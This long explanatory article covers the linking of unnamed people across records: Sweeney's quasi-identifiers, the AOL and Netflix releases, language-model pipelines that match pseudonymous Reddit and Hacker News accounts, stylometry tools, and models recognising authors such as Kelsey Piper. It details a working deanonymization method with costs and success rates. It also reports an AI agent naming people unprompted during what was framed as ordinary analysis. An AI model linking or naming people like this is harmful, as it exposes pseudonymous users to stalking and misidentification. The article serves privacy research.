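# How AI assistants should handle requests to link unnamed people across images and accounts

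## What it means to link people without naming them

Linkage means concluding that two or more records belong to the same person. A record can be a photograph, a post, a forum account or a list of film ratings. Someone can link records without ever learning the person's name. Researchers have worked for decades on automating this process, and AI assistants that read text and look at images can now do some of it for anyone who can type a question.

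Requests to link unnamed people can be ordinary. One user uploads two holiday snapshots and asks whether the woman in the background of one is also in the background of the other. Another pastes in comments from two forum accounts and asks whether one person wrote them all. A third uploads 400 pictures from a club's events and asks the assistant to sort them by who appears in them. None of these users asks for anyone's name. A rule against naming strangers would not, by itself, stop an assistant from fulfilling these requests, even though a stalker could word them the same way a club secretary would.

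### Linking, naming, inferring and locating

Discussions of privacy often fail to distinguish linkage from naming, attribute inference, and locating. Naming attaches a civil identity, such as a legal name, to a record. Attribute inference estimates something about the person behind a record, such as their age, job, or illness. Locating works out where the person is, or was when someone took the picture.

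Linking records, naming a person and inferring their attributes can each happen without the others. A security guard who notices the same man in a red coat on three screens has linked three records without knowing his name. A reader who guesses that the writer of a post is a nurse in her fifties has inferred two attributes without linking any records. But linking makes naming and inference easier because it combines clues. If one post mentions night shifts on a hospital ward and another names a village, a great many people could have written either one, but few could have written both.

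European data protection guidance separately tests whether a supposedly anonymous dataset allows singling out (isolating one person's record), linking, or inference. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) argues that the singling out and linking tests are largely redundant, because an attacker who joins two tables wants the unknown columns and the join is incidental. This is a fair point about tables of attributes, but it fits less well when someone deliberately keeps two accounts separate, because what they want to hide is that both accounts are theirs.

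### One comparison or many

The snapshot request requires pairwise matching, which means deciding whether two given records belong to the same person. Search involves looking for one person's records in a large collection. The folder request requires clustering, or sorting records into groups, one per presumed person.

Pairwise matching, searching and clustering are closely related mathematically. Grother, Micheals and Phillips, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002 Performance Metrics*, treat one-to-one verification of a face as a search through a list with a single entry. The operations differ in how many people they involve. Pairwise matching involves the two records the user picked. A search might compare the target with a million profiles, nearly all belonging to people with no part in the matter. Clustering 400 pictures with one face in each takes up to 79,800 comparisons (400 × 399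 ÷ 2) and creates a file on everyone in the folder, including people the user had never noticed.

Mistakes multiply too, in a way that a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Suppose a system compares 10,000 pairs of photographs, and 100 of the pairs actually show the same person. The counts below are made up.

| | System asserts a match | System asserts no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person | 80 | 20 | 100 |
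| Different people | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Precision is the share of asserted links that are correct, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%. Recall is the share of true links that the system finds, here 80 out of 100. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system calls a match, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.

So a seller could truthfully advertise a 1% false match rate for a system whose matches are wrong more often than right. Pairs of different people vastly outnumber true pairs, so a system that wrongly matches 1% of them can produce more false matches than true ones, even if it finds 80% of the true pairs. If only 10 of the 10,000 pairs were true, the same system would find 8 of them and add about 100 false matches, lowering its precision to roughly 7%.

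In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used language models to match accounts. They say the difficulty of a search depends on the number of candidates and the chance that the person is among them. If that chance is very low, almost any guess is likely to be wrong, so they let their system abstain and count precision only over the guesses it makes.

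NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a US government evaluation, reports separate false positive rates for one-to-one comparison and one-to-many search. A false match rate of one in 10,000 seems negligible when comparing two photos, but comparing one photo against those of a million strangers at that rate would produce about a hundred false matches.

### Unlinkability

Linkage destroys a property that privacy engineers call unlinkability. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010), in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*, define it from the standpoint of a particular observer, whom they call the attacker. Two items, such as messages, actions or people, are unlinkable if the attacker "cannot sufficiently distinguish" whether they are related. Pfitzmann and Hansen add that what the attacker does may be ethical and legal.

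Pfitzmann and Hansen also explain how "sufficiently" could be measured. Take two messages from a forum with 50 members, any of whom might have written either. If the observer puts the probability of a common author close to 1 in 50, the messages are unlinkable for that observer. If reading them raises the estimate to 60%, much of the unlinkability is gone, even though a common author hasn't been proven. Pfitzmann and Hansen call the change in unlinkability after an observation the unlinkability delta. They hold that the delta is never positive, because an observer who forgets nothing can't get worse at linking. They add that phrasing and repeated grammatical errors can link messages, and that encryption can't remove these links for anyone able to read the messages.

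This definition doesn't depend on names. An observer might use timing to work out that several encrypted messages belong to one transaction without knowing who is making it. Pfitzmann and Hansen call a person anonymous when an observer cannot pick that person out from a set of possible people, the anonymity set, which links tend to shrink. They rejected defining anonymity as an attacker's failure to find a real name, because that definition presumes agreement on who may attach real names to people and doesn't work where real names are irrelevant.

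This explains why some pseudonyms protect people much more than others. A pseudonymous account is held under a lasting handle that is not the holder's real name. Someone may use one handle everywhere, or a new one for each role, correspondent or even transaction, and anonymity grows stronger as each handle covers less of the person's life. Linking the handles undoes this separation by combining several narrow pseudonyms into one broad one, even if the person's name remains unknown.

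### Postcode, birth date and sex

The best-known early demonstration relied on only ZIP code (the American postcode), birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then at Carnegie Mellon University, bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave those three fields along with each voter's name and address. Many states were collecting hospital records without names, and these often contained the same fields. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) calculated that two sexes, five ZIP codes and a century of birth dates make 365,000 possible combinations, while Cambridge had 54,805 voters. With nearly seven combinations for every voter, many people will have one to themselves.

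Latanya Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that ZIP code, birth date and sex together probably made 87% of the US population unique. The figure fell to 53% when she replaced the ZIP code with the town or city, and to 18% when she used the county. She called such a combination a quasi-identifier, meaning a set of ordinary details that together identify a person uniquely or almost uniquely.

Sweeney's 87% estimate is still widely quoted but may be too high. In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) put the share of unique people at 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could not explain the gap because he lacked the details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected it came from the coarse way the 1990 census reported ages by ZIP code. Golle's figures are safer to use because he described his method so that others could repeat it. He also found that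 the share falls to 0.2% when only the year of birth is known, rather than the full date.

The three fields linked a hospital record to a voter entry, which revealed the patient's name because voter lists contain names. The same fields would have linked the hospital record just as well to an entry in a file without names.

### The AOL search logs

In the summer of 2006 AOL, a large American internet company, posted a file of its customers' web searches for academics to use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission, *Request for Investigation and Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2006), which put the release at roughly 20 million queries by about 658,000 users over three months. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number that was the same on all of that user's queries.

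In *A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749*, New York Times reporters Barbaro and Zeller (2006) describe how they identified an AOL user from her list of searches. The list included searches for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the same surname, and homes sold in a particular subdivision. Many people could have typed any one of these, but together they led the reporters to a 62-year-old widow, who confirmed that the searches were hers. AOL had already linked the searches to one user, and the reporters needed no sophisticated technique to identify her, as *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) points out.

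Releasing the 20 million queries without linking them to each other would have protected her far better, but it would not have protected everyone. EFF counted 175 searches that appeared to contain Social Security numbers and more than 10,000 that appeared to contain street addresses. AOL apologized, and Jesdanun (2006) reported in *Privacy breach spurs AOL shake-up* that its chief technology officer left and two other employees lost their jobs.

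The widow's list also shows how a correct link can lead to a false conclusion. She had searched for "hand tremors", "dry mouth" and "bipolar", so a reader might have thought she was seriously ill. She told Barbaro and Zeller that she looked up medical conditions for her friends.

*Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) tests the European Commission's measures for anonymizing Google search data that competition rules would make available. About 44% of the search records were unique. Some could still be linked to one another through rare details, such as a query in a minority language or an Irish postcode that the filters had missed.

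### The Netflix Prize

In the AOL case, reporters narrowed down who a user might be by reading the search logs, whereas the attack on Netflix's data was a calculation over a fixed pool of records. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) draws this contrast when it revisits both cases with AI agents.

In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars for a better way of recommending films. It gave contestants about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that subscribers could be reliably found in the data, although Netflix had assured the public that even people who knew all their own ratings probably could not reliably find themselves.

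Their attack starts with a few films a subscriber has rated, roughly what the person thought of them, and roughly when they rated them. It works because the data are sparse. Each subscriber has rated a tiny fraction of the films on offer, and most people's selections are unusual. For the great majority of subscribers, nobody else in the dataset had rated even a moderately similar set of films.

The algorithm then gives every record a score. A record earns points for each film it shares with the scraps, and more points the closer the rating and date are. Rare films count for more, because sharing an obscure documentary is much stronger evidence that two records have one owner than sharing a blockbuster. The weight of a film is 1 ÷ log(number of subscribers who rated it), so one that 100 people rated weighs two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 rated.

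Some record always scores highest, even when the person is not in the data, so the algorithm checks how far the best score is above the second-best. It divides that gap by the standard deviation of all the scores and reports no match if the result is below 1.5. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this safeguard by deleting the target's record and running the search again. With high probability, the algorithm correctly reported no match.

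Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. These figures come from simulated clues, which the researchers made by taking data from the records themselves and blurring it.

For a real test, the researchers used public film ratings from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). IMDb's terms restricted automated collection, so they tried only a few dozen users and found matches for two. The best candidates for those two were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runners-up, while the gap for nearly everyone else was no more than 2. Gaps that large are very hard to attribute to chance, but nobody could confirm the matches, and the researchers present them as a proof of concept that cannot show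 what share of IMDb users could be found.

The link exposed everything the subscriber had rated in private. Narayanan and Shmatikov inferred one man's politics from his opinions of two documentaries, which seems reasonable. They also wondered whether his dislike of *Super Size Me*, a film about fast food, implied something about his physical size. The same kind of guess would have led someone to conclude, wrongly, that the AOL widow was an invalid.

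They also raise a problem about future privacy. Suppose a subscriber whose Netflix ratings have been exposed opens an account elsewhere under a new handle. If she mentions more than a trivial amount about the films she rated, anyone holding the old data can connect the new handle to her old record and to anything already linked to that record.

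## Matching accounts by what people write about

The Netflix Prize attack needed structured data listing films, ratings and dates. Most of what people post online is prose. Over three years of forum comments, someone might mention that she keeps bees, works nights, grew up in Leeds and can't stand a particular director. An investigator could compare those details with another account's, but would have to spend hours reading both. Lermen and colleagues argue that this effort, more than any technical obstacle, has protected ordinary pseudonymous users, and that language models remove the need for it.

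### How the matching works

Their system takes one account, called the query, and a pool of candidate accounts. It must either pick the candidate that belongs to the same person or abstain. It works in four stages.

In the first step, extraction, a language model reads the posts, discards those that reveal nothing about the writer, and condenses the rest into a short profile with details such as location, work, family, hobbies and opinions.

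To search for a match, the system then turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar profiles. Comparing two lists is much faster than having a model read two profiles, so the system can compare the query with every candidate and keep the closest few. In a test on Reddit histories, the closest candidate was the correct one for about 60% of queries, and the correct one was among the closest 15 for about 80%.

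A reasoning model then reads that shortlist. Embeddings capture overall resemblance, but the model can give weight to one odd detail that two profiles share, or rule out a candidate who hated an actor the query account praised. It can't recover a match that the search missed, so in the Reddit test this stage could find at most about 80% of people.

The last stage, calibration, determines when to abstain. Each proposed match gets a confidence score, and the researchers raise the minimum score until, for example, 99% of the remaining guesses are correct. They then report recall at that precision. Embedding similarity worked poorly as a confidence score. When they ranked Reddit queries by their similarity to the best candidate, queries with a true match in the pool ranked barely higher than queries without one.

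They tried two replacements. In the first, the model outputs a confidence level for each match. In the second, a model compares proposed matches two at a time and picks the more plausible one, and the results over 15 rounds are used to rate each match, much as chess players are rated. The second method needs a large batch of targets, so it doesn't help someone looking for a single person.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals by AI models could stop such a system, since each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking.

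### Linking one pseudonymous account to another

Two of the experiments link accounts without producing a name. People who keep two accounts separate don't publish the connection, so the researchers split individual Reddit accounts in two to create pairs they knew belonged to the same person.

In one experiment, the researchers split each account's history into an earlier and a later half. They chose people with at least three years of activity and at least 100 comments in each half, and dropped the year around the split so that the halves wouldn't discuss the same news. They used the earlier halves of 5,000 accounts as queries and searched a pool containing the later halves of those accounts, plus 5,000 later halves from other people. For comparison, they also adapted the Netflix attack to match halves by the subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) where the comments were posted.

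| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extraction and search | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning over the shortlist | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With reasoning and the tournament | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Lermen and colleagues describe the last figure as a third of all users. A search for one person should give a result closer to the row above it, because there is no batch to run a tournament on. The comparison with the older method is also a little unfair. That method used only a list of forums, while the language models used the comments, so the gap is partly due to the models having more information.

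In the film experiment, both methods used the same data. It covered 9,781 people who posted during 2024 in Reddit's main film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones. A language model turned their posts into lists of films, each with an estimated rating and a date. The task was to match each person's list from the main forum with their list from the smaller ones. At 99% precision, the new system matched 2.8% of people and the older method matched none.

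The average hides a steep slope. What mattered most was how many films a person had mentioned on both sides.

| Films mentioned on both sides | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Even these figures exclude the hardest cases, because the researchers dropped anyone whose two lists had no film in common. The tournament did worse here than the model's own confidence scores, finding 0.7% at 99% precision compared with about 3%. Lermen and colleagues point out that the model judging the tournament was much weaker than the one that scored the matches.

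*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* uses the original Netflix ratings to test whether AI agents can match records without a purpose-built algorithm. Each agent received a pool of 1,000 subscribers and a small, deliberately imprecise part of one subscriber's history, and was told to compare films, ratings and dates. With eight ratings, the agents and the old algorithm all found the right record at least 97% of the time. With two, an agent running GPT-5 found it 79.2% of the time and one running Claude 4.5 found it 53.3% of the time. The old algorithm scored 56.0% when it allowed dates to be up to 14 days off and 60.2% when it allowed 21. The 21-day result is the fairer comparison, because the researchers had shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The right record was always in the pool, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would pick the wrong person when there was no match.

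Chatbot conversations can be linked this way too. Some companies sell anonymous access to chatbots by passing on a customer's prompts without the customer's account details. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether the chatbot's provider could still tell which earlier user had written an anonymous conversation. They compared embeddings of real conversations and counted a user as found if the system correctly linked at least one of that user's conversations. It found 50–75% of users in a set of coding sessions and up to about 10% in a general set.

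The coding result is based on only about 30 people, who may be easy to recognize because developers return to the same projects. Both results also come from a setting at which the system wrongly matched 10% of the people it had no records for. If the system had records for half of the users, at least about half of its matches among general users would be wrong.

Pham and colleagues also had software group anonymous conversations by author, with no known users to compare against. They scored the groups from 0 to 1, combining how much of a conversation's group came from its author with how much of that author's writing the group included. The software scored 0.4 to 0.6, while crude baselines such as random grouping scored 0.1 to 0.3. The conversations were short, with a median of 45 to 58 words each. In early trials, having a language model reconsider the shortlist did not improve the results,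 although it had in the Reddit experiments. On the coding data, there was little for it to correct because the system's first choice was usually right when it was confident enough to guess.

### Attaching a name to an account

Lermen and colleagues' largest cross-platform test starts from a known person and looks for their pseudonymous account, as a suspicious employer or a former partner might. The researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles, which show people's real names and careers, to a pool of about 89,000 active accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They knew the correct matches because the owners had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their Hacker News biographies. Before the test, they had a language model remove those links, along with names and other direct identifiers.

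At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. The adapted Netflix attack, which compared 332 attributes such as employers, schools and programming languages, found 0.1%. Search alone found 4.4%, so almost all the gain came from having a model read the shortlist of 100 candidates. Letting the model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1%, but made no real difference at 90% precision.

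I̶t is easy to read too much into the decimal point.

At that precision the system made about 450 guesses and got four or five wrong, and a figure that depends on so few errors can change a lot. In their analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% at the same precision with the full pool. A safer estimate is between a third and just under a half.

They also tested agents that search the open web, with no pool of candidates. Each agent received a summary of a Hacker News account, stripped of direct identifiers, and had to identify the owner. The agents correctly named 226 of 338 people, or 67%. They named the wrong person 25 times and abstained on nearly all the rest, which gives a precision of 90%. The agents did less well in two smaller Reddit tests, where they named 13 of 25 academics, with five mistakes, and 9 of 36 people who had discussed their careers, with one mistake.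 Many of the career posts were generic talk about software, with no employer or project to narrow the search.

Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name at the success rate on Hacker News. Lermen and colleagues say the same work could take a human investigator hours. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) also treats the low cost of linking fragments of information from different platforms as a root cause of the privacy risk from AI agents.

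The people in those tests weren't really hiding, so Lermen and colleagues also tried the agents on people who had been promised some privacy. They used interviews that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had published after removing identifying details, and picked 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The agents appear to have named nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge this by hand.

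Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews in that collection and found 43 matches, or 3.4%, after several rounds of checking. Because nobody could confirm those matches, they also built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had identified themselves in question-and-answer threads on Reddit. On these, the five best of 15 model set-ups named 47–48% of the people, taking between 41 seconds and a little over four minutes each on average. The main difficulty was finding the right web page, since the agents gave the person's name 91% of the time once it had appeared in a search result.

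The gap between 3.4% and 48% has more than one cause. A smaller model analyzed the real interviews, and the artificial ones were based on people with public web pages about themselves. Still, the gap suggests that success rates measured on people who are easy to find online are a poor guide to the rates for everyone else.

An agent may also name someone without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* includes constructed cases in which an anonymous record and a second source share a few clues. When the request was framed as ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 still identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases.

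### When the person may not be in the pool

The precision figures for the four-stage system assume that every target has a match waiting in the pool. A user who wonders whether an acquaintance has a secret account doesn't know that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for what happens to precision when some targets have no match:

Precision = πTPR / (πTPR + πFMR + (1 − π)FPIR)

- π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool.
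- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly. It is the same thing as recall.
- FMR is the share of those same people for whom the system picks the wrong candidate. It counts whole searches, whereas the false match rate in face recognition usually counts comparisons between two images.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of people with no match for whom the system picks someone anyway.

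This example uses invented rates, with a TPR of 0.45 and an FMR and FPIR of 0.005 each. If everyone has a match, π is 1 and the last term is zero, so precision is 0.45 ÷ 0.455, or about 99%.

If only one target in a hundred has a match in the pool, 10,000 searches will include 100 targets with a match. The system links 45 of them correctly and, on average, 0.5 to the wrong candidate. It also picks a candidate for about 50 of the 9,900 targets who have no match. That makes 45 correct links out of about 95, a precision of about 47%. If only one target in a thousand has a match, precision falls to about 8%.

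Lermen and colleagues applied the formula to the Reddit histories split in time, using the version without the tournament. They report that this version could still find about 9% of matchable people at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This is their most surprising result, but the evidence for it is thin. They estimated the FPIR from about 5,000 people with no match, and with matches that rare, a single false alarm among those people would have pushed precision far below 90%. They must therefore have seen no false alarms at the threshold behind this result.

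By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a system that makes no errors in 5,000 searches could still have a true error rate as high as three in 5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, a million searches with 100 findable people would produce nine correct links and about 600 false ones, a precision of 1.5%. The true precision could be almost anywhere between 1.5% and 100%, and a far larger test would be needed to narrow that range.

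### How far the results carry over

People who link to their LinkedIn page on Hacker News have little reason to be careful about what they say there. The researchers removed the most obvious identifiers but kept employers, universities, local businesses and the names of colleagues, and they acknowledge that the profiles they gave the agents are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. But removing handles made the tests harder than real cases in one respect, because many people use the same nickname or picture on several sites, as *Profiling for Pennies* notes.

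Split accounts are also easier to match than real pairs because both halves of a Reddit history come from someone who was posting as usual. A person who opens a second account to talk about a divorce or an illness may never mention beekeeping there, and in the film experiment, recall dropped quickly when two records had little in common.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for these reasons. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still hold for real accounts, because a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often on an average profile. That depends on the system staying well calibrated, which Wen and Li found varies by model. In six of their set-ups, 89–97% of the answers marked as high-confidence were correct. Without web search, two models became more cautious and their precision stayed above 93%. A third, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, kept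 giving confident answers, and the precision of those it rated most confident fell from 99% to 55%.

It is also unclear how well matching would work with larger pools of candidates. On the Hacker News test, recall at 90% precision fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool. Extrapolating that trend gives recall of about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for a hundred million, but the largest pool tested held 89,000. For the split Reddit histories, the estimate of 35% at a million is based on only three pool sizes, the largest being 10,000. Lermen and colleagues call it a coarse extrapolation with large margins of error.

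A small pool of similar people can be harder to search than a large, mixed one. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether models could pick out a paper's author from a list of candidates. The models did best when the other candidates came from unrelated fields. When the other candidates worked on similar topics, recall was 61% or 51%, depending on which database they came from. Someone looking for a particular nurse's second account would probably have to tell that nurse apart from other nurses, which is the harder case.

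Finally, the models' training data may include some of these accounts. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training collections include Reddit and Hacker News. They argue that memory doesn't explain their results, because the system did better when the model reasoned for longer. That argument was sensible at the time but has since weakened.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single new Reddit comment and asked for the writer's username. The models had no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 got 31% right, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had come out less than two months earlier. A correct answer links the comment to an account, not to a legal name. Since the comments were newer than the models' training data, the models must have recognized the writers from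 older posts.

Longer reasoning also helped on accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar. Its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest effort to 44% at the highest, although there were only 19 such accounts. Reasoning can evidently recover faint memories as well as weigh evidence, so an improvement with effort doesn't rule out memory. The later stages of Lermen and colleagues' system mostly work from short summaries, which probably leaves less to recognize, but they have no experiment that separates recalling an account from weighing the evidence.

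Fable 5.2 recognizes some writers from memory much more reliably than others. It identified the writers of 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same subreddit over the past year, and of 2% of those by people who hadn't posted there at all. Desai and colleagues ran the test five times, and the model named the writer correctly in all five runs for only one of 281 comments by users unfamiliar to it. To identify such users, someone would still need a pool of candidates or a web search.

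## Matching accounts by writing style

People's writing style can identify them even if they never mention personal details such as their job or town. Stylometry uses measurable writing habits to attribute texts to an author or link them to each other. Scholars first used it on literary and historical questions, such as who wrote the disputed essays in the *Federalist Papers*. It assumes that every author has a distinctive style that stays largely the same across subjects. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (2019) calls this the human stylome hypothesis and treats it as useful but open to question.

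### Counting common words

The most useful habits for matching accounts are ones that writers barely notice. People differ in how they use function words such as "the", "of" and "but", which appear whatever the subject is. Punctuation also varies, as do short sequences of characters, which can capture a word ending, a contraction or a missing space after a comma.

A well-known way to compare such habits is Burrows's Delta, which the literary scholar John Burrows published in 2002. It starts with how often each common word appears in each text. Comparing those frequencies directly would give "the" far too much influence, because it is so common that an ordinary wobble in its frequency can outweigh a striking difference in a rarer word. Burrows therefore standardized them:

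zᵢ(A) = (fᵢ(A) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here fᵢ(A) is the frequency of word i in text A, μᵢ is the average frequency of that word across the whole collection, and σᵢ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. Delta is the average gap between two texts' standardized frequencies over n words:

Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |zᵢ(A) − zᵢ(B)|

A smaller Delta means more similar styles. This example uses invented frequencies per 1,000 words for three accounts, with the standardized values in brackets.

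| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 50 | 8 | 58 (+1.0) | 66 (+2.0) | 54 (+0.5) |
| of | 25 | 4 | 21 (−1.0) | 23 (−0.5) | 21 (−1.0) |
| but | 6 | 2 | 10 (+2.0) | 9 (+1.5) | 4 (−1.0) |

On the raw counts, C looks slightly closer to A than B does. The differences between A and C add up to 10, compared with 11 for A and B. By Delta, B is closer to A. The Delta for A and B is (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 3, or 0.67, and for A and C it is (0.5 + 0 + 3.0) ÷ 3, or 1.17. A and B both use "but" much more than most people do, and C uses it less.

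Real analyses use hundreds of words. As with the Netflix scores, the closest match may still be a stranger.

Newer systems learn which features of writing to measure. Researchers train a neural network on many pairs of texts, some by one author and some by two, until it gives texts by the same author similar embeddings. The network can pick up habits that nobody thought to list, but it is hard to tell afterward which ones it relies on.

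### Keeping the topic out

Those habits may include an author's choice of topic. If each author in a test collection sticks to their own subject, a system can score well by recognizing subjects rather than style. It would then link two unrelated people who both write about beekeeping. Researchers can guard against this by counting only function words, by testing on authors who change subjects, or by training on pairs of different people who write about the same thing.

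*One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite a text in neutral wording, then measures how much a sample of someone's writing helps the model predict the original wording. Because the neutral and original versions have roughly the same meaning, any help should come mainly from style.

It is harder to separate the effects of style and facts when a model simply names an author. Desai and colleagues, who gave models a single comment in their Reddit test, also tested research papers. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 only five keywords for each of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two people working on that problem. One of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time, and 53% of the time with the title and abstract. When the model read the full text and guessed the author, it was right 76% of the time. The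 topic alone was a weak clue, but the full text contains many more facts as well as more evidence of style. In peer reviews, a single fact can make a large difference. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of published reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, and for 17% of the rest.

### From 20 candidates to 100,000

Stylometry has long worked well on small groups. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* cites a system that picked the right author out of 20 with almost 98% accuracy. It had 30 to 92 articles by each author, each only 84 to 346 words long.

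*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) traces the worry that internet users could be identified by their writing to a 2000 paper by Rao and Rohatgi, which studied 68 people who had each posted at least 5,000 words. In 2012, Arvind Narayanan, who had helped devise the Netflix attack, and his colleagues tried 100,000 blogs in *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification*. They measured 1,188 features of each post, including character frequencies, capitalization and sentence structure, according to *Privacy in Social Media* (2018). Their system's first guess was right just over 20% of the time, compared with one in 100,000 for a random guess. Letting it abstain when unsure raised its precision above 80% but roughly halved its recall. They also tested it on people who had written two blogs, which is closer to the problem of linking two accounts.

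Short texts are still difficult to match by author. *AuthBench* (2026) tests how often a model places another text by the same author among its five closest matches. The best models did this for about 19% of short texts, 22% of medium ones, 44% of long ones and 54% of extra-long ones. Models built to compare texts did best on the short texts, and a general language model, Llama 3.1, did best on the long ones.

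### The Hacker News tools

On November 26, 2022, a programmer with the handle costco published a website that let anyone match accounts by writing style. A visitor entered a Hacker News handle and saw the 20 accounts with the most similar writing. The site linked handles only to other handles and did not name anyone. In the post announcing it, *Show HN* (costco, 2022), the programmer put the cost at $8 for a day's server rental and said the aim was to show how easily such a tool could erode privacy.

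The method only counted common words, short phrases and character sequences, and compared the counts. One user said it had found all of his roughly ten old accounts. Another, who regularly abandoned accounts and started new ones, looked up four of them, and each time the other three ranked just below the one searched for.

The site always listed 20 accounts, so many users who had only one account also got a full list of matches. For someone with one other account, at most 5% of the list could be correct. The site put stronger matches in bold, but one user with a single account had 19 bold matches, and another commenter guessed that about 30% of bold results were right. As costco explained, appearing on a list didn't show that two accounts belonged to the same person.

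Some resemblances had little to do with individual style. Russian speakers were grouped with other Russian speakers. One user's closest match was someone he had been arguing with, and each had quoted the other at length. The site's moderator thought his matches were mostly people who, like him, posted many links to old discussions.

Users also argued at length, without settling it, about whether one account secretly belonged to the founder of Hacker News. Believers pointed to shared interests and turns of phrase. Skeptics replied that plenty of users try to write like him, and one said that the top match for his own account had a higher score and was definitely someone else.

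A determined reader can use even an inaccurate list to link accounts. One commenter looked up the dormant account of someone who had become notorious, read the recent comments of three accounts on the list, and concluded that all three were that person writing under new handles. He didn't name the dormant account, but another user's second guess fitted his description.

Costco removed links to the results for some frequent commenters, citing privacy. A separate discussion, *What are the implications of Hacker News alt accounts being revealed?*, was about whether the site should exist. One participant compared it to punching someone in the face to show them they should learn kung fu. Others replied that competent snoops could already do this and that users were better off knowing. Both sides have a point, but the site did make the method available to people who would never have written the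 code. The site later went offline.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer known as antirez who created the database Redis, rebuilt the tool in 2025. He had also developed Redis's new feature for finding similar lists of numbers, which *Announcing vector sets, a new Redis data type for vector similarity* (Trollope, 2025) introduced that April. A week later, a user called grep_it (2025) shared Sanfilippo's account of the rebuild in *Reproducing Hacker News writing style fingerprinting*. Sanfilippo's version compared how often people used the 350 most common words. When he tried 10,000 words, it captured people's interests more than their style.

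One user found three old accounts among the top four results, and others found none. Sanfilippo himself thought the technique was poor at exposing secret accounts, because people often post too little from them. User reports can't show whether he was right, since anyone whose secret account was found had a good reason not to say so.

Jeff Kaufman ran a more careful test on two smaller forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. In *Linking Alt Accounts* (jefftk, 2023), he said he had looked at the output only enough to be fairly sure that it worked, and he published neither the code nor the matches. That protected the people involved, but nobody else can check how often the links were right.

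### Claude and Kelsey Piper

Those tools needed writing from both accounts, but a language model that has memorized an author's other work may need only one text.

The journalist Kelsey Piper privately tested new AI models by pasting in her unpublished writing and asking who wrote it. She announced on April 17, 2026 that a model had finally passed, according to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words of unpublished* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 identified her from only 125 words of a draft about a television series, she explains in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (Piper, 2026). ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander.

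Piper had turned off the memory feature and used a private chat. She got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the API, which lets programmers use a model without the chat app. The draft was clearly the start of a political column, which narrowed the list of likely authors, but Claude also named her as the author of a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. She thought its explanations were often nonsense, made up after the fact.

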